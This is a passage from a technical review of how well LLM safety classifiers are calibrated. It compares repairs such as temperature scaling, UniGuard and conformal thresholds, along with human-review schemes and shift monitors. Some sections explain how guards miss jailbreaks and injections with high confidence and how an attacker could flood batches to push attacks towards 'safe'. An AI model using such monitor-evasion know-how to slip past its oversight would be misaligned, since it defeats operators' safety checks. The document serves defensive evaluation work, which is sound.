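The table below shows ECE averaged over all the guards that Liu and colleagues tested on each task. The last row averages the results for the ten response models instead of pooling their replies.

| Mean ECE (%) | Original | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 21.1 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary replies | 21.3 | 19.8 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
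| Jailbreak prompts | 50.8 | 49.1 | 43.9 | 54.2 |
| Replies to jailbreaks | 20.3 | 18.1 | 24.6 | 17.9 |
| Replies to jailbreaks, by response model | 24.8 | 23.4 | 30.3 | 25.3 |

Some of these averages differ from those printed in the paper. For jailbreak prompts, the paper's averages imply a gain of 10.7 points from contextual calibration, mainly because the original average of 54.0% leaves out WildGuard. The gain is 6.9 points when the same six guards are averaged before and after calibration. For replies to jailbreaks, the paper gives an average of 17.1% for temperature scaling instead of 18.1%, which makes temperature scaling look better than batch calibration.

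For jailbreak prompts, even the best result is a mean ECE above 40%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no single method solves the problem, but recommend contextual calibration for prompts and temperature scaling for replies.

### Where the labelled examples come from

Temperature scaling slightly lowered mean ECE on ordinary prompts, but the seven prompt sets in that average include XSTest, which Liu and colleagues used to choose each guard's temperature. On the other six sets, scaling gave no average benefit, with a mean ECE of 22.0% before and 22.1% after.

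Examples help more when they come from the same dataset as the test data. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues used 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data to choose new temperatures for the three Llama Guards, then tested them on WildGuardMix's test data.

| ECE on WildGuardMix (%) | Original | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
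| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 26.8 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama Guard, replies | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Llama Guard 2, replies | 12.8 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, replies | 11.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

A hundred labels are easy to collect, and using them to correct the scores lowered ECE in all six cases. But the verdicts did not change, so Llama Guard still missed 60.9% of the unsafe prompts.

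An operator also needs examples that resemble future traffic, and these are hard to get when attackers keep changing their methods. Liu and colleagues did not test whether a temperature chosen on one kind of attack works on another.

Temperature scaling can work well for a guard that is already close to calibrated. Na reduced ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5% with a single temperature. In *Guarding the Meaning*, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Llama Guard 3 8B on BeaverTails from 25.6% to 17.4%, but only at a temperature of 5.0, the highest allowed. It slightly increased the smaller Granite Guardian's ECE, from 4.7% to 5.6%.

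### One temperature for many response models

On replies to jailbreaks, nearly all of the improvement from temperature scaling came from two guards. ECE fell from 24.4% to 13.7% for Llama Guard 2 and from 20.8% to 8.8% for Llama Guard 3. For the other seven guards, mean ECE rose slightly, from 19.6% to 20.1%.

The improvement for those two guards mostly disappears when the replies are split by response model. Llama Guard 3's average over the ten models fell only from 27.8% to 25.8%, and Llama Guard 2's from 24.8% to 22.5%. Sampling noise in such small groups explains part of the difference between the pooled and split results. The rest could arise because a guard is overconfident on some models' replies and underconfident on others', and these errors cancel in the pooled figure. A single temperature can then make the pooled scores look well calibrated without correcting either error.

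Temperature scaling also didn't make guards much more consistent across response models. The gap between a guard's best and worst response model averaged 24.1 points before scaling and 22.5 after. Llama Guard's ECE still ranged from 8.9% on Llama2's replies to 46.9% on Solar's. An operator who changes response models would probably need to choose a new temperature using new labelled replies.

### Does contextual calibration suit prompts?

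The evidence for using contextual calibration on prompts depends heavily on test sets that contain no safe prompts. On the two ordinary sets of this kind, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, the method reduced WildGuard's ECE to 0.2% and 0.1%. On OpenAI Moderation, where 69% of the prompts are safe, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%.

For WildGuard, contextual calibration multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.995 / 0.005, or 199, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.005. This shift towards "unsafe" explains both results, because it lowers ECE when every prompt is unsafe and can raise it sharply when most are safe.

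The other guards fit this explanation. The table shows how much the correction multiplies each guard's odds of "unsafe", and the guard's mean ECE before and after.

| Guard | Multiplier | Two all-unsafe sets (%) | Five mixed sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 199 | 5.4 → 0.2 | 18.1 → 33.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 90 | 28.4 → 14.9 | 20.7 → 22.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5 | 8.2 → 4.3 | 19.2 → 19.9 |
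| Llama Guard | 3.1 | 50.4 → 45.7 | 19.7 → 17.8 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 1.1 | 38.0 → 36.9 | 15.5 → 15.7 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 0.42 | 30.1 → 38.2 | 19.7 → 15.2 |

On the all-unsafe sets, ECE fell for the five guards that the correction pushed towards "unsafe" and rose for the one that it pushed towards "safe". On the mixed sets, mean ECE across the six guards rose from 18.8% to 20.7%, and only Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard Defensive clearly improved. The correction pushed Llama Guard, which is too lenient, towards "unsafe" and Aegis-Guard Defensive, which often flags harmless content, towards "safe".

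After contextual calibration, Aegis-Guard Defensive's ECE was within 2.3 points of the uncorrected Permissive version's on every prompt set. The correction seems to have removed most of the difference between the two versions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that contextual calibration fails on replies because longer texts make the bias harder to estimate, but the apparent difference between prompts and replies may be largely a difference in the share of unsafe items. All their reply sets mix safe and unsafe items, so a correction that pushes scores towards "unsafe" would do less well on them whatever their length. With contextual calibration, MD-Judge's average ECE on ordinary replies rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. On jailbreak replies, its ECE rose from 24.1% to 61.5% for Llama2, which rarely complied, but only from 17.9% to 24.8% for Zephyr, which usually complied.

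The gain on jailbreak prompts should be interpreted with the same caution, because those prompts are probably mostly unsafe. Again, ECE fell for the five guards with a multiplier above 1 and rose from 40.4% to 54.5% for Aegis-Guard Defensive.

WildGuard's result on these prompts does not fit the assumption that all of them are unsafe. Based on the F1 discussed earlier, it misclassified at most 13.4% of them. Multiplying the odds by 199 would raise every correct flag to a confidence of at least 0.99, so ECE should have fallen to about 14% or less, but Liu and colleagues report 26.2%. Either at least a seventh of the prompts must count as safe, or some of the published figures must come from different runs.

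### Batch calibration assumes a balanced batch

Batch calibration moves the average score towards one half, so it works best when about half the items are unsafe. Liu and colleagues suspected that changes in the share of unsafe items explained the method's poor results, and their data strongly support this. The table averages ECE over all guards tested on each ordinary set.

| Test set | Unsafe items | Mean ECE before (%) | Mean ECE after (%) |
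|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 13% | 15.0 | 22.6 |
| WildGuardMix (replies) | 17% | 20.5 | 25.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 31% | 19.4 | 20.5 |
| WildGuardMix (prompts) | 44% | 19.4 | 16.2 |
| XSTest (prompts) | 44% | 15.6 | 14.9 |
| HarmBench (replies) | 45% | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| SafeRLHF (replies) | 50% | 22.0 | 20.3 |
| BeaverTails (replies) | 55% | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Aegis (prompts) | 65% | 24.8 | 24.6 |
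| HarmBench (prompts) | 100% | 37.2 | 45.9 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (prompts) | 100% | 16.2 | 35.1 |

Batch calibration lowered mean ECE on every set with between 44% and 65% unsafe items and raised it on every other set. It would push many harmless items towards "unsafe" in ordinary traffic, where unsafe items are rare, and would push attacks towards "safe" during a wave of attacks. An attacker could cause the second error by filling the batch with unsafe inputs.

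### Predicting errors without scores

All these corrections need the guard's probabilities, which some commercial guards don't provide. *CorrectGuard* (2026) instead uses a second model to predict whether a guard's verdict is right. On data from a source the second model had not seen, the best approach was a language model given examples in its prompt. It beat the baseline of trusting every verdict by 10 to 26 percentage points. The second model helped less with more accurate guards, which make fewer errors. Smaller classifiers did less well but needed much less computation.

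### Training on paraphrases

*Guarding the Meaning* tries to make a guard give the same score to different wordings of the same reply. A language model paraphrases each reply, the guard scores all the versions, and training pulls every score towards a common target $\hat{p}$. With $n$ versions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

Here $p_i$ is a safety score, so 1 means certainly safe. The method needs no human labels because its target comes from the guard's own scores.

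The study's main idea is to choose that target based on whether the scores have a long tail on one side. It checks for one by converting the scores to log-odds and using their quartiles. The target is the 25th percentile if a few versions score much higher than the rest, the 75th if a few score much lower, and the 40th, which is slightly cautious, if the scores are roughly symmetric.

For example, suppose five wordings of a reply have safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90. The long tail is on the high side, so the target is 0.25 rather than the mean of 0.49, and training pulls the two "safe" scores down. With scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the tail is on the low side, so the target is 0.75 and training pulls the two "unsafe" scores up. If the reply is harmful and only those two wordings revealed it, training raises the two scores that were correct. Comparing the guard's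 scores with each other can't detect an error that the guard makes on most of the wordings.

The paper reports that training reduced ECE by up to 40%. In its BeaverTails results, the largest reduction is about 35%, and the two Granite Guardians got worse.

| ECE on BeaverTails (%) | Original | Temperature scaling | Paraphrase training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.7 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 12.0 |
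| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 11.8 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.7 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.4 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 22.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.4 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 23.7 |

In a separate comparison, mean ECE over the six guards fell from 27.3% to 24.2%. Using the mean of the scores as the target instead left ECE at 27.3%, and using the median raised it to 28.7%, so the choice of target matters.

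The best temperatures suggest why the guards responded differently to training. After training, Llama Guard 3 needed a temperature of about 3 instead of 5, so it had become less overconfident. The Granite Guardians needed temperatures of 0.75 and 0.57. Values below 1 mean that these guards were underconfident. Training seems to have made all these guards' scores less extreme, which helped the overconfident guards and harmed those that were already well calibrated. It also raised accuracy for five of the six guards (by about two points for Llama Guard 3 8B), which adjusting the temperature cannot do.

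Paraphrase training made "unsafe" verdicts more stable. When replies were rewritten in styles the guards had not seen in training, such as legal prose, the share of confident "unsafe" verdicts that flipped on at least one rewrite fell for all six guards. For Llama Guard 3 8B, it fell from 58% to 37%. However, the share of confident "safe" verdicts that flipped rose for three guards, including Llama Guard 3 8B, where it rose from 6.5% to 10.0%. This may be partly because the trained guards call more borderline replies unsafe.

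The training changes only a small set of added weights, runs on one GPU and does not slow the guard down afterwards. The researchers say that it covers natural variation in wording rather than adversarial attacks, which they did not test. They trained on replies from Qwen and measured ECE on replies from Alpaca, so the gains for Llama Guard carried over to at least one other response model. They did not compare results across several response models.

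### Asking which label explains the text

LLaDA-Guard, the guard from Lek and colleagues, scores a text by comparing how probable it would be under each label:

$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})$$

For response classification, the text is the reply, and the model receives the user's prompt as context under both labels. An unsafe prompt therefore affects the score only if it changes the reply's likelihood under one label relative to the other.

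LLaDA-Guard uses a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. It hides 15% of the tokens at random and measures how well the model predicts them when told that the text is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe. It repeats this with $K = 3$ random selections. If $S_k$ is the set of tokens hidden in round $k$ and the text has $n$ tokens, the estimate for label $y$ is

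$$\hat{\ell}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n}{|S_k|}\sum_{i \in S_k}\log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens}, y)$$

The unsafe score is the sigmoid of $\hat{s}$, the difference between the two estimates. Suppose a 40-token prompt's hidden tokens have an average log-probability of −2.00 under "unsafe" and −2.05 under "safe". The difference is 0.05 per token, or 2.0 for the whole prompt, which gives a score of 0.88. In a 400-token prompt, the same difference per token would give a total of 20 and a score indistinguishable from 1. The formula does not correct for length, so the model has to learn to keep the differences small in long texts.

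The sigmoid also assumes that safe and unsafe items are equally common. An operator whose traffic is 1% unsafe would need to subtract about 4.6 from $\hat{s}$, using the base-rate correction described earlier.

Training combines two goals. With $y^*$ the correct label,

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{BCE}\big(\sigma(\hat{s}), y^*\big) - \lambda\,\hat{\ell}(y^*)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss (binary cross-entropy), which rewards a high score for unsafe texts and a low one for safe texts. It depends only on the difference between the two estimates, so it could be low even if the model predicted the text badly under both labels. The second term rewards the model for predicting the text well under the correct label.

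LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE in its developers' audit, at 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for the largest Qwen3Guard. It had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven test sets (replies from XSTest) and came sixth on two, but its average was low because it did not do very badly on any of them.

The comparison with Qwen3Guard also depends on how researchers scored that guard. Lek and colleagues, who counted its "controversial" label as unsafe, measured an average ECE of 18.3% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and BeaverTails, compared with 11.4% for LLaDA-Guard. *UniGuard* reports an average of only 4.3% for the same Qwen3Guard model on those benchmarks. The model's F1 also differed between the studies on the two prompt sets, perhaps because they treated "controversial" differently. On BeaverTails, though, F1 was nearly the same in both studies (86.4% and 86.0%),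 while ECE was 10.5% in one and 2.1% in the other.

In the same-weights experiment described earlier, one-word verdicts lowered LLaDA-Guard's average AUPRC from 91.6% to 88.9%. Lek and colleagues do not report ECE for these verdicts, so it is unknown whether comparing labels is what improves calibration.

Averaging may help calibration. On validation data, LLaDA-Guard's ECE fell consistently when it used several random selections of tokens instead of one. A standard guard might also benefit from averaging, for example over several wordings of its instructions.

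This method takes more computation to run than the others. With two labels and three selections, LLaDA-Guard processes each text six times, while a one-word guard processes it once. The method also requires a different kind of base model, so an operator can't add it to an existing guard. Training on 40,000 labelled examples took under seven hours on one GPU.

Lek and colleagues warn that better calibration on their benchmarks does not guarantee robustness to jailbreaks designed to defeat the guard. They did not compare calibration across the models that generated the responses.

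### Penalising overconfidence during training

*UniGuard*, from October 2026, is the only one of these repairs that trains directly on confidence. It took 1,000 labelled cases from public safety datasets and used a language model to rewrite them as conversations, records of an AI agent's actions, and records of several agents working together. It then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard on all the versions.

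The confidence loss compares the guard's confidence $c_i$ in one version with $r_i$, the average probability it gives to the correct label in other versions of the same case:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[0.2\,\max(0,\, c_i - r_i - 0.05)^2 + 0.1\,\max(0,\, r_i - c_i - 0.05)^2\Big]$$

The average is over the $N$ versions that have at least one partner with the same label. The penalty for overconfidence is twice the penalty for underconfidence of the same size, and gaps of up to 0.05 have no penalty. If $c_i$ is 0.95 and $r_i$ is 0.60, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. If the two values are swapped, it is 0.009.

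This loss does not penalise every confident error. If the guard is 95% confident in the wrong label for one version and assigns 95% to the correct label in the others, $c_i$ and $r_i$ are equal and the penalty is zero, so correcting the error is left to the ordinary classification loss. In training, each batch contained only two versions of a case, so $r_i$ was based on only one other version and could be far from the guard's typical performance on the case.

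The main test used three benchmarks in unfamiliar formats. ATBench contains agents' actions, PolicyGuardBench checks agents' actions against a written policy, and DynaBench does the same for conversations.

| ECE (%) | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 49.2 | 41.4 | 39.5 |
| UniGuard without the confidence loss | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 |
| With temperature scaling instead | 22.4 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
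| With contextual calibration instead | 17.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 |
| With Thermometer instead | 9.1 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| UniGuard with the confidence loss | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

Thermometer, which trains a second model to choose the temperature, came within about three points of the confidence loss on each benchmark, so an operator who can't retrain a guard might get most of the benefit from it. However, the comparison is flawed because its rows don't all describe the same trained guard. Temperature scaling cannot change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, yet F1 on PolicyGuardBench is 66.8% without the confidence loss and 64.7% with temperature scaling.

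The whole training procedure changed almost nothing on ordinary prompts and replies. Average ECE over eight tests was 6.5% both before and after, probably because the original guard was already well calibrated on them.

The threshold result mentioned earlier comes from these benchmarks. The researchers chose a confidence threshold that left at least 80% of verdicts on development data automatic. With the confidence loss, 73% to 78% of verdicts on the three benchmarks stayed automatic, compared with 34% to 42% without it. But the automatic verdicts were less accurate with the loss, with an F1 on ATBench of 75.0%, compared with 87.5% without it. The guard without the loss decided fewer and easier cases automatically. To show which guard is better at choosing cases for human review, the researchers would have to compare the two at the same share of automatic verdicts.

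UniGuard adds little overhead to running a guard of this size, but it requires retraining all the guard's weights and generating thousands of synthetic examples. Some training conversations include attempts to get around a refusal, but the evaluation doesn't test jailbreaks separately or break down results by response model. Its large gains have therefore been shown for new input formats, but not yet for jailbreaks or for responses from different models.

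## Deployed moderation: access to scores, human review and monitoring

The repairs in the previous section need a guard's scores and some labelled examples. Operators of live systems often lack one or both, because some commercial services return a label or a tier instead of a score, and most live traffic is unlabelled. Providers have published little about how well their scores are calibrated in use, so most of the evidence below comes from researchers testing methods that operators could adopt.

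### What moderation services return

In 2025, the large providers reported moderation results in different formats. OpenAI's moderation service returned a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returned severity levels, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails returned confidence tiers from "none" to "high", and Google's Gemini interface returned probability levels from "negligible" to "high".

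None of these formats is a calibrated probability by itself. A severity level describes how bad the content is, not how likely the verdict is to be right. A tier such as "medium" provides no number to compare with accuracy. Even a score between 0 and 1 may not be a probability, which is why Liu and colleagues left commercial services out of their audit.

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested moderation services such as Azure and Bedrock, alongside open guards, on over 100,000 items based on companies' and regulators' written policies. They reported no score-based measures such as AUPRC because Azure and Bedrock exposed no explicit unsafety scores. They also saw no clear evidence that the token probabilities of open guards could serve as calibrated unsafety scores. The table shows how many unsafe items some of the guards flagged.

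| Unsafe items flagged (%) | Social media messages and posts | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, older text model | 7.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI, newer multimodal model | 14.7 | 9.1 | 46.9 |
| Azure Content Safety | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 27.9 | 53.0 | 79.7 |
| WildGuard | 85.1 | 77.1 | 86.2 |

Much of this gap may come from policy rather than detection ability. A service designed to detect hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm would not be expected to flag advice on insider trading. But an operator who reads "not flagged" as "safe" would be badly wrong on such material, and the service's response includes no warning of this.

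An operator can still attach probabilities to tiers by labelling a sample from each. If 120 of 400 sampled replies in the "medium" tier are unsafe, a reply in that tier has about a 30% chance of being unsafe, give or take 5 percentage points. This estimate goes out of date when the base rate or the attacks change, as any calibration does. Tiers also limit the choice of threshold, since four tiers allow only three useful cut-offs.

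### What laboratories disclose

Laboratories that build classifiers into their own products tend to publish error rates at one operating point. Anthropic reported in 2025 that input and output classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks against one of its models from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers therefore let through about 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked (4.4 / 86). These figures don't measure calibration, because classifiers that were certain about their misses could produce the same results as classifiers that were unsure.

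In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Rerouting changes the threshold calculation from the first section because a false alarm harms the user less than a refusal. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which gives a threshold of 0.1. If wrongful rerouting is only a tenth as bad as wrongful refusal, the threshold drops to 1/91, or about 0.011. The operator then needs the classifier's scores to be accurate very close to zero, where confident misses occur.

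### Choosing which verdicts people review

Human review is another way to use an imperfect score. *Abstention* means that the system leaves a case undecided, and *escalation* means that it passes the case to a person or a stronger model. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes two arrangements. In one, a language model screens a queue of mostly harmless reports and takes out those it classifies as acceptable. In the other, the model and a person rate the same item, and more people review it if the two ratings disagree and the model is confident enough. Only the second arrangement can reveal harmful content that the model confidently classified as acceptable, because nobody sees the reports taken out of the queue in the first.

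Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict is right. The moderator answers with a single digit for "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" or "the policy doesn't cover this". The predictor combines the probabilities of the possible answers, the moderator's stated confidence, and whether it chose one of the two inconclusive answers. If the predicted probability that the verdict is right falls below a chosen threshold, the case goes to a person. The inconclusive answers also help to direct the case, since a gap in the policy is for whoever writes the policy to fix.

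The table compares this predictor with simpler rules, such as escalating whenever the top answer's probability is low. It covers GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on OpenAI's moderation dataset, about 900 in total, of which 150 were wrong. The counts of errors caught are approximate because they are calculated from the published F1 scores.

| | No review | Review by top probability | Review by trained predictor |
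|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts sent to people | 0 | 339 | 148 |
| Wrong verdicts caught | 0 | 120 | 105 |
| Error rate of the remaining verdicts | 17% | 5% | 6% |

The predictor caught nearly as many errors with less than half the reviews, but the published savings overstate this improvement. Bachar and colleagues report that the cost fell from $127 with no review to $38 with the predictor, a saving of 70%. Their formula adds the cost of each missed error and subtracts the cost of each caught error, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. They set the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of an error. If the benefit is counted only once, the cost in units of one error is 150 with no review and 45 + 0.64 × 148, or about 140, with the predictor, a saving of 7%.

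Human review is more worthwhile when errors are more serious. If one error counts as much as 20 reviews, the combined total of errors and reviews, measured in reviews, is 3,000 with no review, 1,048 with the predictor and 939 with the simpler rule. The simpler rule has the lower total only because it sends more cases to people. An operator who weighted errors this heavily would set the predictor to escalate more cases too.

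The method carried over unevenly to a second dataset of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For one Gemini model, the predictor's AUROC for separating right from wrong verdicts was 68%, compared with 75% for the simpler rules. Neither dataset is adversarial, and the study left out dedicated guards such as Llama Guard because their categories did not match.

### Errors that do not look doubtful

Even without attackers, about 45 of the 150 wrong verdicts in that test looked reliable enough to skip human review. Biswas argues that attacks make this problem much worse. A rule based on the detector's own confidence escalates the inputs the detector is unsure about, but the missed injections in his tests had average scores between roughly 0.001 and 0.007, which made them look like the safest inputs in the queue.

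He did not test human review, but every miss by his three small classifiers scored below 0.028, so a policy of reviewing everything between 0.1 and 0.9 would have sent none of these misses to a person. I think the argument is right for those detectors. It applies less to the guards that gave uncertain scores under jailbreaks in the earlier audits, because their misses may well fall in the review band.

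A predictor like the one above might do better than raw confidence because it uses more information. In Bachar and colleagues' tests, the inconclusive answers helped most with two of the Gemini models. But every signal comes from the same moderator, and if it doesn't recognise an attack, it may show no doubt in any of them.

Random checks avoid the problem because they don't depend on the score. If the guard passed 10,000 inputs and 20 of them were attacks, a reviewer who checks 1,500 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one attack. That is a lot of work for one attack, and it won't stop the others in time. But it gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate, which reviewing only doubtful cases cannot.

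### Scores that grade severity

Operators also differ in how strict they want to be. A children's education service may block a reply that a forum for crime writers would allow, even when both know exactly what it contains. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard to score the severity of risk from 0 to 100. A strict operator blocks at 20, a moderate one at 40 and a lenient one at 60.

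Ding and colleagues call this score "calibrated" in the sense that it matches severity, so a score of 70 does not mean a 70% chance that the content is unsafe. A single severity score cannot also show whether the guard assigns a high probability to mild harm or splits its probability between harmless and extremely dangerous.

The training scores came from a language model that followed a written rubric. The researchers then rescaled each score to fit the dataset's original label, from 0 to 40 for safe items and from 40 to 100 for unsafe ones. A rubric score of 50 became 20 if the label was "safe" and 70 if it was "unsafe". After this step, the language model's severity ratings agreed with people's on 72% of prompts and 65% of replies, so the training scores are fairly noisy.

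The guard's test set had 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-reply pairs, and people checked and corrected the severity labels. Existing guards got a separate threshold for each level of strictness, chosen on validation data.

| F1 on prompts (%) | Strict | Moderate | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
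| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard, fixed thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

The first row is calculated from the test's design and does not appear in the paper. Half the test items are harmless and the other half are spread evenly over four levels of severity, so the share that counts as unsafe is 50% for the strict operator, 37.5% for the moderate one and 25% for the lenient one. This falling share alone lowers F1. If a guard always caught 85% of unsafe items and flagged 15% of safe ones, its F1 would fall from 85% to about 74% between the strict and lenient settings. Part of Qwen3Guard's 16-point drop therefore comes from the smaller share of unsafe items, not from how it handles severity.

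The row also explains Llama Guard 3's strict result, which is exactly what flagging everything would give. Its best threshold apparently blocked every prompt.

FlexGuard's advantage in the moderate and lenient settings is too large for the base rate to explain, since all the guards were tested on the same items. A guard trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels doesn't seem to learn to rank degrees of harm. Jailbreaks are one of the seven risk categories in the test, but Ding and colleagues don't report them separately in their main comparison.

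### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction is another way to handle unreliable scores. It uses labelled examples to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, without turning the scores into probabilities, and it needs only their order.

Suppose an operator wants to catch at least 95% of attacks and has 99 known attacks that played no part in training the guard.

1. Score all 99 attacks with the guard.
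2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Multiply the target by one more than the number of attacks, rounding up if necessary: 0.95 × 100 = 95.
4. Set the threshold at the 95th highest score, and block anything that scores at least that much.

Now a new attack arrives. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 95% chance of landing in the top 95 places, and in that case its score is at or above the threshold. In general, with $n$ attacks and a target $\gamma$, the threshold is the $k$-th highest score, where $k = \lceil (n+1)\gamma \rceil$, and

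$$P(\text{new attack blocked}) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge \gamma$$

The argument holds even if the guard is badly overconfident. It assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new attacks would not change their joint distribution. Attacks drawn independently from the same source satisfy this.

The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 attacks in the calibration set, the true catch rate for any one threshold varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The guarantee covers attacks overall, not each kind of attack, and it doesn't limit false alarms. A guard that scored inputs at random would also meet the target, but it would block about 95% of harmless traffic.

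If the sample is too small, the operator can guarantee the target only by blocking everything. With 15 attacks, for example, step 3 gives 0.95 × 16 = 15.2, which rounds up to 16, but there are only 15 scores. A 95% target needs at least 19 attacks, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

### A guarantee for whole conversations

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applied this idea to multi-turn attacks. The system scores each turn as it happens and ends the conversation when the score crosses a threshold. It succeeds if it ends the conversation before the user sees the first harmful reply.

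To set the threshold, the operator collects malicious conversations and marks the turn where each one first succeeded. The method picks the least strict threshold that stops enough of them in time. With 60 conversations and a target of 90%, the threshold has to stop 55, since 0.9 × (60 + 1) = 54.9, which rounds up to 55. Only whole conversations have to be exchangeable, so the turns within one can depend on each other.

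Any score can be used in this procedure. Zhang and colleagues used the probabilities from six existing guards, along with a measure of how far each turn lies from ordinary harmless turns. The probabilities detect known kinds of harm, while the distance measure detects anything unusual. The researchers tried summing the two, stopping when either crossed its own threshold, and stopping only when both did.

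A language model generated attacks using 13 strategies on 10 topics, and other models responded. Another test used attacks written by people. The researchers found no statistically clear violation of the guarantee across 78 combinations of dataset, guard and setting. The guarantee also held in tests calibrated on only 15 to 60 conversations.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on the rate of false refusals. The next table shows how many attacks still succeeded when this rate was fixed at 5% of harmless conversations. The target models were instructed to comply readily, so the result depends mostly on the guard.

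| Attacks that succeeded (%) | Attacks by a Gemini model | Attacks written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 47.6 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 21.2 | 56.2 |
| WildGuard | 13.0 | 62.9 |
| Conf-Guard, best version | 12.5 | 47.2 |

On the Gemini attacks, WildGuard and Conf-Guard differ by one conversation in 208. On the human attacks, Conf-Guard did clearly better than WildGuard, but nearly half still succeeded against it. The system could meet a guarantee to block 95% of those attacks only by refusing a large share of harmless conversations.

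Zhang and colleagues then deliberately broke exchangeability by calibrating on ten of the strategies and testing on the other three. The guarantee still held for most of the guards but sometimes failed, for example when the score came from the 86-million-parameter version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. They consider this fairly robust. The result is encouraging, but without exchangeability the guarantee no longer applies in theory, and whether it holds in practice depends on whether the new attacks happen to score like the old ones. All 13 strategies also came from the published literature, and a newly invented one could differ more from those used for calibration.

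The robustness tests don't include calibrating on one response model and using another in deployment, which would also break exchangeability. The guarantee covers only one conversation at a time. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Noticing a change without labels

An operator whose guarantee depends on stable traffic needs to know when traffic changes. Labels would show a change, but they may take days or weeks to arrive. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether a guard's scores alone are enough to detect such a change.

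The monitor keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and compares them with a fixed reference set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 40% of recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.5. The alarm threshold comes from runs in which the traffic is harmless and does not change.

Leong tested the monitor with Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two small classifiers on five kinds of change, such as paraphrased harmful prompts and prompts in a mixture of languages. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. In 694 of them (86.8%), the alarm came after the change and a matching run without the change raised no alarm. In the other 106, the alarm came before the change or the unchanged run also raised one. Detection took about 40 inputs on average with the 100-score window and about 46 with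 the 200-score window. It was slowest for Llama Guard 3 on mixed-language prompts, at an average of 94 inputs over both windows.

This was an easy version of the task because each run switched abruptly from only harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The monitor was therefore detecting a change in the share of unsafe content as much as a change in wording. Leong states that it does not measure a loss of accuracy. In mixed streams, the monitor reliably detected harmful prompts only once they made up about 20% of the input. A method that adds up small deviations over time detected a 4% share in simulation, but took around 930 inputs. Attacks presumably make up less than 4% of most live traffic.

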